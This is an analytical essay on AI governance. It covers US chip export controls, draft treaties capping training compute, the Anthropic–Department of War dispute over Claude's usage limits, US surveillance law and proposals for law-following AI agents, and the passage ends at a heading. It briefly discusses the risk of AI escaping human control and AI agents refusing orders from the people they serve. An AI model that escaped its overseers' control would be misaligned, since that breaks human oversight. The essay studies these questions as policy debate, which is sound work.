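Each country in the middle tier could import chips with a combined "total processing performance" of 790 million through 2027. This measure combines a chip's speed with the length of the numbers it handles. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, scores 15,824, so the quota equalled about 50,000 H100s. Data centre operators that met security conditions could apply for separate allowances.

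The rule exempted small orders. A buyer could import the equivalent of about 1,700 H100s a year without a licence, and these did not count towards the country's quota. The exemption was generous, since that many H100s cost roughly $50 million at 2025 prices. The White House expected it to cover most orders, especially those from universities and medical institutions. The rule therefore limited large accumulations of computing power and left small buyers free, which is roughly what supporters of scale-based regulation want.

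The rule also covered model weights, the trained parameters that make up a finished model. Without this control, a country with few chips could have acquired a finished model instead of training its own. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* applied the control only to certain advanced closed models, whose developers do not publish the weights, and set the threshold at 10^26 training operations.

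The national quotas never took effect, so there is no evidence of how well they would have worked. Most of the requirements were due to apply from 15 May 2025, but two days earlier the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it in the meantime. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* notes that BIS also promised a replacement. A year later, BIS (2026) still described a policy of non-enforcement in its guidance to exporters.

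### Chinese companies in foreign data centres

An older restriction remained in force after the withdrawal. Since November 2023, exporters have needed a licence to supply advanced chips to any company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells. The restriction applies wherever the company operates. But a Chinese developer could still rent time on chips in someone else's data centre in, say, Malaysia.

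Direct chip sales to China became easier for a while. In December 2025 the administration agreed to let approved Chinese customers buy Nvidia's powerful H200 chip in return for a share of the revenue. The next month BIS began to consider such sales case by case instead of presuming it would refuse them. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, sellers had to certify that American buyers had enough chips, and a third party in the United States had to test the chips being sold. Sellers also had to check their customers and guard against remote access.

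On 19 November 2026 a new rule restricted the remote rental of advanced chips. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters now need a licence to supply advanced chips for a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies based in China, Macau or an arms-embargoed country. The word "significant" sets a threshold, so a very small rental should not trigger the requirement.

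The rule also requires licences for exporting advanced chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, because buyers there might pass them on. Qualifying buyers with American headquarters are exempt if the exporter reports the sale. An American cloud company in Malaysia can therefore expand more easily than a Malaysian competitor, so the rule may strengthen the large American cloud companies as well as restrain China, which is its purpose.

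The rule could slow Chinese developers considerably. Unnamed sources told The Business Times in November that the Chinese AI company Moonshot expected the gap between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it lost this access entirely. That is only a forecast, but it suggests that chip controls can affect a company working near the frontier. They would affect a Chinese police force using older software much less.

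### Military, human-rights and commercial reasons

When BIS introduced the chip controls in 2022, it said China was using the technology to build advanced weapons, make faster military decisions and commit human rights abuses. The White House's summary of the AI Diffusion rule also mentioned mass surveillance, along with weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks. Concern about oppression was therefore a stated reason for these controls, but not for the American state laws on frontier AI.

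The tiers did not fit the human-rights reason very well. Switzerland, a long-established democracy, had the same quota as Saudi Arabia, an absolute monarchy that imprisons its critics. Gupta and Reddie (2026) argue in *The LLM Mirage* that the tiers sorted countries by their alliances and their place in supply chains. The 2019 listings of Xinjiang's police bureaus fit the human-rights reason much better because they named the agencies responsible.

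The export rules always had commercial aims too. The White House's 2025 summary called it essential that the world's AI run on American technology. The Commerce Department withdrew the rule citing burdens on American industry and damage to diplomatic relations. The H200 arrangement went further by giving the government a share of the revenue, and therefore a financial reason to approve sales.

Gupta and Reddie think the reasons shifted so easily because officials had never defined which uses of AI they wanted to prevent. Without a definition, nobody had to show that a looser rule would still prevent them. This explanation of the 2025 withdrawal is convincing. The November 2026 rule is harder to explain as commercial policy, since it probably reduces American chip makers' sales. In announcing it, BIS (2026) cited national security and the worldwide adoption of American technology, and did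 not mention human rights.

China has begun to build similar controls. On 16 October 2026 its commerce ministry proposed restricting exports of 23 AI technologies, including some for models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* reports that the draft covers deploying restricted models abroad, but not access to them through websites, apps or programming interfaces. The draft also exempts technology that developers have already made public. Until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI*.

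One of the ministry's stated aims is to prevent misuse, which could in principle help people in the autocracies and weak democracies that import Chinese surveillance AI. But for that to happen, Chinese officials would have to refuse foreign police the kind of tools their own government uses in Xinjiang.

### Treaties that would cap training

An export rule doesn't limit how many chips the exporting country itself can use, but a treaty could bind the United States and China as well as their customers. In 2025 several groups proposed specific limits, none of them designed to prevent oppression. The limits were meant mainly to stop anyone from building AI that people could not control.

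The strictest proposal is a draft treaty of fifteen articles from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that expects superhuman AI built with present methods to cause human extinction. The treaty appears in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The other proposals with figures are *Building the Pause Button* by Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues, and *Keep the Future Human* by Anthony Aguirre. The table uses a comparison from *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), with computing speeds converted into H100s.

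| Proposal | Training ban above | Licence or monitoring above | Computing speed that needs a licence or monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP | 10^22 FLOP | More than 16 H100s |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | No figure | No figure |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | About 100 H100s |
| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | About 1,000 H100s |

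At the chip rental price and efficiency that Denain and Wu assumed, training with 10^22 operations costs about $22,000, with 10^24 about $2 million, and with 10^27 more than $2 billion. Bans at the highest thresholds would therefore affect only a few giant companies and governments, while the lowest monitoring threshold would cover training that a modest research grant could pay for.

Scher and colleagues chose low limits because nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous, and because better methods keep increasing what the same amount of training can achieve. Their ban would have covered models that were already public in 2025, such as DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train. People could keep using existing models but could not give them more than 10^23 operations of further training.

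An Executive Council would govern the treaty, with the United States and China as its first members. Each could veto decisions by the technical body that ran inspections and updated the thresholds. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), members could impose sanctions on anyone trying to build superintelligence and, as a last resort, carry out limited military strikes.

### A national laboratory, a company and a university

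MIRI's draft requires any group of connected chips more powerful than 16 H100s to be in a declared facility that inspectors can monitor. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Running at half their top speed with 8-bit numbers, they would take 7.3 days to perform 10^22 operations, the threshold for monitoring, and two years to perform 10^24, the threshold for the ban. Someone with an undeclared cluster of that size could reach the monitoring threshold fairly easily, but would find it impractical to reach the ban threshold.

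Under the draft treaty, a defence ministry's laboratory that used 10,000 H100s for weapons simulations and reading intercepted messages would have to declare the chips within 120 days, even if it never trained an AI model. It would then have to update the list every 90 days. But the draft allows more automatic monitoring and less physical access for foreign inspectors at sensitive sites. The laboratory could also keep using existing models to read intercepted messages, because the treaty limits training and research.

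A company with 100,000 H100s could keep its chips and continue to sell access to its existing models. It could not train a new model using more than 10^24 operations without a special exemption, which the technical body might grant for something like medical technology. For a training run between 10^22 and 10^24 operations, the company would have to submit its code, let inspectors examine the training data and use only methods from an approved list. It would then need written permission from an American and a Chinese inspector, both on site.

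These limits would stop the company from pulling further ahead, which is the most useful thing the treaty could do about power concentration. But they would also protect the company's position, because it could keep selling a model trained with 10^26 operations while a newcomer could not use that much computation to train a rival.

A university laboratory with exactly 16 H100s would not have to declare them. MIRI says a well-funded university laboratory has a cluster of about this size, so many researchers work close to the threshold. If the laboratory bought a seventeenth chip, it would have to declare the cluster and might have to move it to a larger data centre and use it remotely. Even with 16 chips, a student whose training run lasted ten days instead of seven would need the same approval as the company.

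The draft treaty's restrictions on research have no size threshold, so they would apply even to individual researchers. They could bar a professor who discovered a much cheaper way to train general-purpose models from publishing or teaching it, even if the work needed only pencil and paper. American and Chinese officials could interview researchers in nearby fields, and the treaty's technical body could monitor where they worked. Research on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis, would remain unrestricted.

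### Finding hidden chips

Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcement into three tasks: preventing misuse of monitored chips, tracking new chips and finding hidden chips. The first two stay manageable at low thresholds, because inspectors, cameras and other instruments can check chips whose location is known, and only a few factories make new ones. Finding hidden chips becomes much harder as the threshold falls.

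A facility with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs large cooling equipment that satellites can usually detect. At 1,000 H100s, the cooling equipment looks like a hotel's or a hospital's, and 100 H100s fit in a 12-metre container. MIRI's proposed limit is 16 H100s, less than 1/600 of the number that satellites can usually detect. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that roughly a million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips cannot be traced to an owner, although intelligence agencies may know more.

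Governments would therefore have to find small clusters through sales records, interviews with technicians, informants and police investigations. Howard warned that a licensing law would require similar monitoring of private computers. The MIRI draft tries to avoid this with a limit well above what hobbyists own, but the police would still need a way to find out who had bought more than 16 chips.

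A state is harder to check than a university. A government can search its own universities, but foreign inspectors need its cooperation to enter a military site. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, warns that states may refuse to let a treaty cover chips in sensitive military data centres. If they do, the treaty could restrict universities more tightly than the security services, which are far more able to oppress people.

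Chips that report their own use might eventually make inspections less intrusive, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* finds that the tools a treaty most needs are the least developed. Reliable meters inside chips could take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to become widespread enough.

### Abuse by the governments that enforce the treaty

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that an authoritarian government could misuse centralised data centres, monitored training runs and a system for tracking researchers. But they argue that the current course is more dangerous, because a private company might build a superintelligence that follows orders, leaving perhaps one to ten people in control of the most powerful technology in the world. To limit abuse of the treaty itself, they suggest control by several countries, narrow legal powers and transparency.

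Scher and colleagues' comparison is fair for anyone who expects a superintelligence that obeys its owners. But they think developers are not on course to build one that anybody could control, so their reply depends on an outcome they consider unlikely. Their proposal rests mainly on the argument about extinction, and readers who reject that argument have much less reason to accept the new powers.

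The draft's safeguards mostly protect the treaty. Whistleblowers could get asylum for reporting hidden chips, prohibited research or other serious risks of human extinction. An official who revealed that the government was using its list of AI researchers to harass critics would probably not qualify. Inspectors would have to keep training data confidential, which would help protect the people whose records it contains.

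The Executive Council could also require chips that it can switch off remotely when it cannot verify compliance. The United States and China would both have to agree, and their rivalry offers some protection against using this power for other purposes. But neither has much reason to object to how the other treats its own citizens. The articles restrict the development of AI and do not cover a police force's use of a permitted model to decide whom to arrest.

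### Hanson's objection about falling costs

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, argues on Overcoming Bias that limits on powerful AI would have to cover more and more countries and companies. He estimates that the cost of getting AI to answer a fixed set of hard questions has fallen about tenfold a year over four years, plausibly between threefold and thirtyfold. A treaty between the United States and China might be enough while only their companies can build dangerous systems. As costs fall, many other countries will be able to build or rent systems with the same abilities.

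Even the slower estimates support the objection. Scher and colleagues say better methods reduce the computation needed to train a given ability by about a factor of three each year. At that rate, an ability that takes 10^24 operations today would take about 1.2 × 10^22 in four years. The undeclared cluster of 16 H100s would then need nine days to train it, instead of the two years it needs now.

Regulators could instead supervise only the most advanced systems at any time and stop supervising older ones. Hanson replies that if the rules slowed the leaders, others would catch up and become subject to the rules too. He also sees no clear boundary between AI and other software, and points out that agencies tend to expand their powers over time. In his view, the result would be close to a world government with authority over most computing. If he is right, the treaty would create the kind of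 concentrated power that a law against oppression should prevent.

Barnett, who also works at MIRI, accepts much of the premise. He writes that limits on computing would probably become unworkable if a single consumer graphics chip could one day train a catastrophically dangerous model. But he concludes that governments should act sooner, because once people know how to train models with less computing, that knowledge is almost impossible to take back. He wants governments to track chips, keep chip production concentrated, develop monitoring tools and start talks, so that they could restrain AI later if they decided to, but he does not ask for an immediate halt.

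MIRI's treaty would also try to stop costs from falling, by restricting research into better training methods and more efficient chips. If methods stop improving, a threshold need not fall. This is the strongest answer to Hanson's objection, which is very hard to answer without such restrictions. The serious drawback is that the rules would have to govern ideas as well as data centres.

Keeping the option open also burdens small actors. Barnett recommends limiting direct sales of AI chips to small buyers and encouraging them to rent computing power from large data centres. This would make the chips easier to track, but universities and start-ups would depend on a few cloud companies. A future government would also inherit the tracking system and could use it to help restrain someone's use of AI, whatever its reasons.

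### How governments use small AI systems

Gupta and Reddie use the term "LLM mirage" for the belief that an AI system's danger depends mainly on how much computing went into it. Large language models (LLMs) need far more computing than most other AI. Gupta and Reddie argue that armies and police forces get much of what they need from small systems built for one task with specialised data.

Gupta and Reddie's main example is Ukraine, whose army uses models about a thousand times smaller than the smallest language models and runs them on computers roughly a fourteenth as powerful as one H200 chip. They also describe Zhousidun, a Chinese-origin image dataset for training software to recognise radar and missile parts on American and allied destroyers. No proposed treaty threshold would come close to covering Ukraine's models or the Zhousidun dataset.

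A state could also run large-scale face recognition with fewer chips than these limits cover. A cluster of sixteen H100s is small enough to escape the monitoring MIRI proposes. Running at a quarter of their top speed, the chips could process about 165,000 faces a second with the *ArcFace* face-recognition network. An interior ministry could use them to convert a photo of every resident of a city of ten million into facial vectors in about a minute. The 1,700 chips that one buyer could have imported each year under the AI Diffusion rule's exemption would be about a hundred times faster.

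Gupta and Reddie also point out that people in Africa, Southeast Asia and Latin America already live with imported surveillance systems that do not use language models. Rules on frontier AI can make it harder for researchers in those regions to build their own systems, without restricting the imported ones.

Supporters of compute limits can fairly reply that they are trying to prevent AI from escaping human control or designing its own successor, which a small model that recognises warships will not do. Gupta and Reddie's evidence that Chinese companies have trained excellent models on chips that complied with the export rules also weakens their case less than it seems to, because it may show only that the United States set its early limits on chips too high. Moonshot's reported concern suggests that access to computing still matters.

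Gupta and Reddie would replace compute thresholds with tests of what AI systems can do and how people use them. They define AI weaponisation as the intentional use of an AI system, or its immediate ability, to cause physical, digital or psychological harm, to gain an asymmetric advantage in conflict, or to materially help with either. This definition could cover a ministry that uses face recognition to hunt down protesters. But because it includes ability as well as use, it might also cover a hobbyist's copy of the same program.

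## When the government is the user: Anthropic and the US Department of War

A government can buy very capable AI from a company instead of building it, but the company may refuse to supply it for some purposes. Anthropic did this in a dispute with the US Department of Defense, which has called itself the Department of War since September 2025. The department wanted to use Anthropic's model, Claude, for anything the law allowed. Anthropic would not permit mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI system chooses and attacks targets by itself. By October 2026 the department had stopped using Claude, and two federal courts had reached opposite conclusions about whether the department had treated Anthropic lawfully.

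### What Anthropic's terms excluded

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the history, most of which was undisputed. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and from March 2025 the department had its own versions, called Claude Gov. Their terms of use were looser than those for ordinary customers and permitted offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis. The two exclusions applied throughout, but the department still granted Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance and, in July 2025, signed an agreement with the company worth up to $200 million over two years.

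The exclusions were promises in a contract, and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them. It could not read the department's prompts, or alter or shut down a model the department had installed. If officials had broken the terms, the company would probably have found out only if someone leaked it or a contractor mentioned it.

In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. The department told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept the two exclusions. In January 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put similar wording into every contract for AI services.

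### The ultimatum and the penalties

Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave the company three days to accept. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might sabotage government systems. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions. The two threats contradicted each other, since the first implied that the company was a danger to national security and the second that it was essential to it.

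Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The government then took three measures:

- On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with six months for the Department of War and some others to phase it out.
- About an hour later, Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic, even if the work had nothing to do with defence.
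- On 3 March Hegseth formally declared Anthropic a supply chain risk, which excluded it from the department's contracts and from subcontracts for the department's work.

Anthropic estimated that these measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, and more than a hundred worried business customers contacted the company. The government's lawyers later conceded that Hegseth had no legal authority for the second measure.

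### Who should decide how an army uses AI?

The department mainly argues that the armed forces should be controlled by the president and Congress, whom voters elect, rather than by the unelected executives of a software company. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, makes the argument more carefully. It says a company may criticise the government and decline its business but cannot expect to become embedded in military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations".

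There was also the practical argument that soldiers must be able to rely on their software. Under Secretary Emil Michael said Anthropic's leaders had told the department in December 2025 to call them in real time if it needed an exception to one of the limits. An Anthropic executive later questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation abroad. Before the penalties, Amodei assured the department that the company did not object to that use. But an officer planning the next operation might still prefer a supplier that did not question how its software was used.

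According to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*, the department says it does not intend to use Claude for either of the excluded purposes. If so, the exclusions would barely have limited what it did in practice, and the department was fighting mainly over who sets the terms.

Anthropic accepted that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions. It claimed only that it need not supply a tool for uses it considered wrong or unsafe, and it repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier. It objected to autonomous weapons largely because it thought Claude could not yet do the job reliably. Its objection to surveillance went beyond reliability, and a promise to obey the law would not remove it. Amodei wrote to the department that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance of Americans that "existing law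 was not written to address".

Both sides could have had most of what they wanted if the department had simply bought its AI elsewhere. Hegseth told Amodei that the department had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns. Switching was harder than it sounds because other companies' products also used Claude, including the Maven Smart System, which Palantir runs and the military uses to sort and analyse intelligence. That explains why Claude was excluded from military systems, but not why the housing finance agency also had to stop using it.

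### Two courts and two laws

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the department had relied on two different laws, each with its own route to court.

| | U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 27 August 2026 | D.C. Circuit, 25 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Whom the law covers | An "adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" who may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
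| Was Anthropic a supply chain risk? | No. Openly refusing a contract term is not covert sabotage | Yes. The company trains restrictions into Claude |
| Why did the government act? | To punish public criticism, which violated the First Amendment | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
| Was the procedure fair? | No. Anthropic should have had a chance to respond first | Yes. A prompt chance to respond afterwards was enough |
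| Outcome | Judgment for Anthropic on most claims | The exclusion under the 2018 law stands |

In the California case, Judge Rita Lin found that the government's technical argument had largely failed. Michael had warned that Anthropic might disable Claude in the middle of a battle, but the government offered no evidence that it could. The government then argued that Anthropic might secretly alter a future version. Lin replied that the department tests each new model before using it, and that many other suppliers could try the same thing. Michael had also emailed Anthropic the day after the formal designation that the two sides were "very close" to a deal, which is odd if he suspected the company of sabotage.

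The D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), a 2–1 decision by the federal appeals court in Washington, gave the department's concerns more weight. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that Claude's restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. In one incident, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial model instead of Claude Gov. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Katsas held that the law he applied "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

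Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought the law was aimed at deception, not at a supplier that openly enforces its terms, and warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. That is a serious danger if the government might become oppressive, because a supplier's refusal is one of the few things that can slow such a government down.

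The two decisions differ more on the government's motive than on the laws. The D.C. Circuit said it did not disagree with Lin's reading of the narrower law. Lin's conclusion about motive is more convincing for the wider measures, since a disagreement over military software hardly explains a ban across the whole government. The appeals court was judging only the exclusion from the department's supply chain, which the refused contract term could more plausibly explain.

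### Where the dispute stands

The department's ban remains in force, and the department stopped using Anthropic's products in October, about two months later than planned. It has turned to Google, xAI and OpenAI, according to *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026) in the Korean outlet iNews24.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Vincent (2026) reported in DefenseScoop on 21 October that seventeen former officials from both parties supported the request. The court had not announced a decision by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that it would probably grant the request, because it had reversed rulings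 in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

### What American law allows the government to learn

An "all lawful uses" standard protects people only as well as the law does. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches, so the police normally need a judge's warrant to enter a home or tap a phone. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 generally requires intelligence agencies to get an order from a special court before wiretapping someone inside the United States. A 1986 law stops telephone and internet companies from voluntarily giving customers' records to the government.

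Courts have traditionally given much less protection to information that people share with a company. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court made an exception for location records, ruling that police need a warrant to obtain a week or more of a phone's past movements from the phone company. But the Court deliberately kept the decision narrow and did not address agencies that buy data instead of demanding it.

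Data brokers sell browsing records, location histories collected from ordinary phone apps, and other personal details. The 1986 law mostly does not cover these brokers, so an agency can buy information from them that it would need a warrant to get from a phone company. The Defense Intelligence Agency, part of the Department of War, told Congress in 2021 that it did not think *Carpenter* required a warrant for such purchases. The National Security Agency has also acknowledged buying records of Americans' internet connections. The House of Representatives passed a bill in April 2024 to stop most such purchases without a court order, but the Senate did not vote on it.

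The labor needed to read all this data used to limit how many people a government could profile. Suppose an analyst needs a day to turn the records bought about one person into a profile of their movements, friends and political meetings. A team of 200 analysts, each working 250 days a year, could profile 50,000 people a year. If an AI model needed one minute per person, 1,000 copies running day and night could profile 1.44 million people a day, and the whole American population in about eight months. Every purchase of data might be lawful, so a contract limited to lawful uses would not necessarily prevent this profiling.

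The department's own rules, based on a 1981 executive order, also restrict what its intelligence units may collect about Americans. The Privacy Act of 1974 limits the records federal agencies may keep about how people use their rights to speech and protest, with exceptions that include authorised law enforcement. These rules would make it harder to profile everyone openly, but a president can rewrite an executive order, and people who do not know they are under surveillance would struggle to sue.

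A contract can fill part of this gap. OpenAI reached an agreement with the department as Anthropic's collapsed. After public criticism, OpenAI announced in March 2026 that it had added wording against the deliberate surveillance of Americans, including through commercially purchased data. If that wording is as strong as it sounds, the department accepted terms from OpenAI close to those it had refused from Anthropic. Outsiders cannot easily tell how strong the wording is, because that depends largely on who decides what counts as deliberate.

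### A large state and a large company

The US Department of War spends close to $1 trillion a year. Its agreement with Anthropic was worth at most $100 million a year, or about 0.01% of that. The department also commands an army and several intelligence agencies, so it could do far more with a surveillance system than any company could.

Anthropic is much smaller than the Department of War, but it is one of the few companies that can build frontier models, and its training shapes how Claude treats all its users. Someone who fears concentrated power could reasonably dislike either outcome, whether the state gets a tool for watching its citizens or a few executives decide what a nation's armed forces can do with their software.

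No size threshold helped settle the dispute. Anthropic is large enough to fall under the stricter duties in California's SB 53, but that law does not regulate sales to the military and excludes lawful federal activity from its definition of catastrophic risk. The department has no revenue and does not sell AI, so the American thresholds for developers do not cover it. Lowering those thresholds would only have brought in more companies. The judges instead argued about the meaning of "manipulate", the right to criticise the government and the right to a fair procedure, none of which depends on anyone's size.

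Anthropic's refusal was also a weak check because the department had other suppliers. If Claude had been the only suitable model, refusing would have protected citizens more, but one company would also have had much more power over the military. Competition among AI companies reduces the danger of one company having that power, but it also makes it easier for a government to find a supplier that will not object.

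### A treaty for governments

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the European Union, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature in September 2024. The treaty covers public authorities, and private companies acting for them, whatever their size. Countries that join must make sure that AI respects human rights and is not used to undermine courts, elections or the separation of powers. People whose rights an AI system seriously affects should be able to get information about the decision and challenge it. The treaty's requirements depend on how likely and how severe the harm is, which suits oppression better than a threshold based on computing operations or number of employees.

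For other private companies, each country may either apply the convention's rules or take different measures to address the risks. The convention is therefore stricter for the state than for business, while American laws on frontier AI are the reverse.

The Council of Europe's convention on AI does not require countries to apply its rules to activities that protect national security, and it leaves out national defence altogether. The EU's AI Act has a similar gap. The convention still requires security activities to respect international human rights law and democratic institutions, but it has no court to enforce this and relies mainly on national oversight bodies and governments' reports on themselves. It would probably not have applied to the Department of War's use of Claude.

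The convention needs five ratifications to come into force, at least three of them from Council of Europe members, and it did not have enough at the end of 2025. The United States signed in 2024 under President Biden, but signing does not bind it to the terms.

### American rules for federal agencies

The White House's Office of Management and Budget sets the main rules for American agencies' own use of AI. Its April 2025 memorandum, M-25-21, focuses on "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. The memorandum presumes that police uses such as facial recognition are high-impact. Before relying on such a system, an agency must test it and assess its likely effects. It must then monitor the system, keep trained people in charge and, where appropriate, give those affected a way to appeal. Agencies had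 a year to comply or stop using the system.

The memorandum has no size threshold, so it would cover a small agency with one face-recognition program. Because it governs what agencies do and not what private individuals do, it would apply to an interior ministry's cameras but not to a hobbyist's photo album.

The memorandum's weakness is enforcement. An agency's own chief AI officer can waive the requirements, and members of the public get no right to sue. For example, the Department of Homeland Security's AI inventory, published in early 2026, classed Mobile Fortify, the face-scanning app that immigration agents use on the street, as high-impact. The inventory also showed that agents were already using the app while its impact assessment was unfinished.

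The memorandum also excludes national security systems. The Biden administration wrote separate rules for these in October 2024, which forbade agencies to track people solely because they had exercised constitutional rights such as free speech. That is one of the most direct rules any government has adopted against political surveillance by AI. But the president can revoke both it and the memorandum without asking Congress, so they are easier to undo than a statute would be.

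### AI systems that refuse illegal orders

Another approach is to build legal limits into the AI. In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe, Ketan Ramakrishnan, Janna Tay and Christoph Winter propose that AI agents should refuse to break important laws, whoever gives the order. They contrast such agents with "AI henchmen", which would do anything their owner wanted. They are especially concerned about agents that do government work, and suggest that the law could require these agents to be law-following before officials may use them.

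Soldiers must disobey clearly illegal orders. If AI agents replaced soldiers and officials, agents that follow the law would preserve some of the protection this duty provides, and might also refuse to help a small group stage a coup.

It also answers part of the department's complaint about Anthropic. The company trains Claude to respect values such as privacy and political freedom, and chooses those values itself. Elected legislators write the law, so an agent that refused only illegal orders would not impose its developer's opinions on the government.

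The main objection is that somebody has to decide what the law means. Suppose a president orders the detention of protesters and government lawyers write an opinion calling it legal. If the agent must accept that opinion, the agent gives little protection against the officials most likely to abuse their power. If it relies on its own reading of the law, the developer that trained it gains much of the influence that Hegseth objected to. O'Keefe and his colleagues recognise that legal questions are often uncertain. A reasonable compromise would be for agents to refuse only clear violations and to follow court rulings where they exist, as soldiers are supposed to do. But lawful oppression would remain possible. For example, such an agent might legally build profiles of every American from purchased data.

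The D.C. Circuit's decision creates another problem in the United States. If training restrictions into a model can make its developer a supply chain risk whatever the motive, a developer that trains its model to refuse illegal orders might risk the same label. The department could say that it never asks for anything illegal, but the refusals that mattered would be of orders it considered legal. Developers would be safer if Congress stated that teaching a model to obey the law is not manipulation.

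## Which actors each threshold catches and which it misses

The laws and proposals are easier to compare if the same actors are tested against all of them. Imagine five, with round but realistic figures:

- a frontier company that sells a popular chatbot with web search;
- a private laboratory that has trained one very capable model and lets only its own staff use it;
- a surveillance firm with 100 staff that sells face searches to police;
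- a security ministry that watches the people of a large city;
- a university group of 12 researchers.

The ministry and the university group have downloaded the same open-weight model. It has 500 billion parameters, and another developer trained it with 2 × 10^26 operations.

| | Company | Laboratory | Surveillance firm | Ministry | University group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue last year | $20 billion | $20 million | $30 million | None (budget of $5 billion) | None (the university has $3 billion) |
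| AI research spending last year | $12 billion | $1.5 billion | $8 million | $5 million | $300,000 |
| AI research spending over three years | $25 billion | $2.5 billion | $20 million | $10 million | $800,000 |
| Its own largest training run | 5 × 10^26 | 2 × 10^26 | 10^20 | 5 × 10^21, adapting the model | 10^21, adapting the model |
| H100 chips | 500,000 | 40,000 | 8 | 2,000, bought over two years | 8 |
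| People it reaches | 120 million monthly EU users for the last two years | Its own staff | 1 billion people in scraped photographs | 10 million residents | Nobody outside the group |

Suppose each actor is in the territory of the law being tested. For the AI Diffusion rule, suppose all five actors are in Switzerland, which had a national quota. "Yes" means the rule's main duties or limits would apply to the actor. The first row includes the federal plan from Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026).

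| Rule or proposal | Company | Laboratory | Surveillance firm | Ministry | University group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Americans for Responsible Innovation's plan; California SB 1047 (vetoed) | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| US executive order of June 2026 | Criteria secret | Criteria secret | No | Criteria secret | Criteria secret |
| California SB 53; Illinois SB 315; New York RAISE Act, amended | Yes | Lighter duties | No | No | No |
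| New York RAISE Act, original | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Great American AI Act (draft) | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| FRONTIER Act, two upper tiers | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| RAISE Act 2.0; Ball and Ramakrishnan's threshold; Anthropic's 2026 thresholds | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| EU AI Act, systemic-risk duties | Yes | Perhaps | No | No | No |
| EU Digital Services Act | Yes | No | No | No | No |
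| EU Digital Markets Act | Not yet | No | No | No | No |
| AI Diffusion rule (withdrawn) | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| MIRI's draft treaty | Yes | Yes | No | Must declare its chips | No |
| Aguirre's treaty proposal | Yes | Licence or monitoring | No | Licence or monitoring for its chips | No |
| EU AI Act, Article 5 bans | Banned uses only | Banned uses only | Yes, for scraping | Yes, for live face recognition | Banned uses only |
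| EU export rules on surveillance tools | No | No | Perhaps, for foreign sales | No | No |
| US memorandum M-25-21 | No | No | No | Yes | No |

The last three rules have no size threshold. In the rows for Article 5 and M-25-21, the ministry's "yes" becomes "no" if the system is only for national security. The table leaves out rules, such as the US Entity List, that name particular organisations, because nobody can tell from an imaginary actor's size whether officials would list it.

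### The surprising results

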